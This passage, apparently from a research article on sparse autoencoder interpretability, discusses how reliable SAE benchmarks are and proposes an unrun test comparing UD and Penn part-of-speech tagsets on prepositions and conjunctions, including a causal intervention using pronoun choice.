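Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation vector, $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are the latents before and after the edit, and $D$ contains their directions. Edits along random directions are another baseline. In one attention head, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing any one of 11.04% of the latents more than halved a link between two number latents. Random directions did the same 11.62% of the time, and they abandoned that set of SAEs.

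The steering experiments of Brinkmann and colleagues show that grammatical latents can control a translation, but not that the model normally uses them to translate. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that their part-of-speech latents have not yet been tested causally.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

The choice of SAE affects every result so far, and researchers often choose one by its benchmark scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection, in May. Two of them performed badly: Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Both test whether removing a few latents affects one concept and spares others. When they removed 500 latents, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs had trained. (Both derive from methods in Marks and colleagues' paper, but the agreement circuits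 do not depend on them.)

The most reliable measure uses probes trained on a few latents for 113 classification tasks. With five latents, a score difference of 0.008 between two SAEs was enough to exceed the noise from rerunning the benchmark. For Targeted Probe Perturbation with 50 latents, the difference had to reach 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Even the better measures did not reliably rank similar SAEs. Across four variants of one design, the rankings from different measures were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each of three training runs.

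An analyst who picks the top-scoring SAE may be picking at random, and another SAE might divide prepositions and conjunctions differently. Any comparison of annotation schemes should use several SAEs, including repeated training runs of the same design.

### A test with two tagsets

The following test is a proposal and has not been run. A first version needs only GUM's two sets of tags and the layer-30 activations that Bondielli and colleagues published, so it requires no new annotation or access to the model.

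1. Fix the activations, the words and the alignment of subwords to words. Choose labels for latents on one part of the treebank and score them on another.
2. Score every latent against every label in each tagset, leaving out latents that fire on only a handful of words. Repeat the search with random labels for each tagset, because the finer tagset offers more chances of a lucky match.
3. Count the latents whose best label changes. Since the names differ, compare the words they cover: divide the number of words with both labels by the number with either, and count a change if the result is below, say, 0.9. For ADP and IN it would be 0.75 in the earlier invented example that includes particles. Report separately the cases where one label merely subdivides the other, as Penn's singular nouns do within NOUN.
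4. Repeat the scoring with parser labels for both tagsets. The tagger must not have trained on the sentences it labels, which rules out most off-the-shelf English models for GUM. This gives four sets of labels, so the effect of changing the tagset can be compared with the effect of tagging errors.
5. Ask several people to tag a sample of difficult words from scratch, then score the latents with and without the words on which they disagree.
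6. Where the tagsets still favour different descriptions, intervene on the latent and measure a behaviour for which the descriptions make different predictions.

Resampling whole documents would show how much the count in step 3 depends on the particular texts. If a script derived one set of gold labels from the other, as is common in English treebanks, the two sets are not fully independent, and a shared error would make the tagsets appear to agree.

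Prepositions and conjunctions would be a good first case. UD and Penn together divide the relevant words into three groups, and the feature's firing rate in each group distinguishes between three descriptions of the feature.

| Words | UD | Penn | ADP latent | IN latent | Latent for prepositions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *from*, *with* | ADP | IN | fires | fires | fires |
| *although*, *unless* | SCONJ | IN | silent | fires | silent |
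| *up* in *give up* | ADP | RP | fires | silent | silent |

Neither tagset has a label for the last column, so an analyst who worked with only one would report an imperfect ADP or IN latent. Ambiguous words such as *before* should be analysed separately.

English pronouns are a convenient outcome to measure in step 6, because *from* takes *him* and *although* takes *he*. If a latent is specific to prepositions, removing it after *from* should make *him* less likely relative to *he*, and copying its value at *from* to *although* should make *him* more likely after *although*. If the latent treats both words alike, removing it might make every word that can begin a noun phrase less likely in both contexts, with little effect on the choice between *him* and *he*. This step requires running the model. Layer 30 is close to the output, where a latent may reflect the coming word more than the current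 one, so researchers should repeat the step in an earlier layer.

A result in favour of the IN tag would apply only to that latent, because other latents in the model could still separate the two classes. The same steps would also work for UD and SUD, using roots and relation labels instead of tags, once rules have converted GUM's trees.
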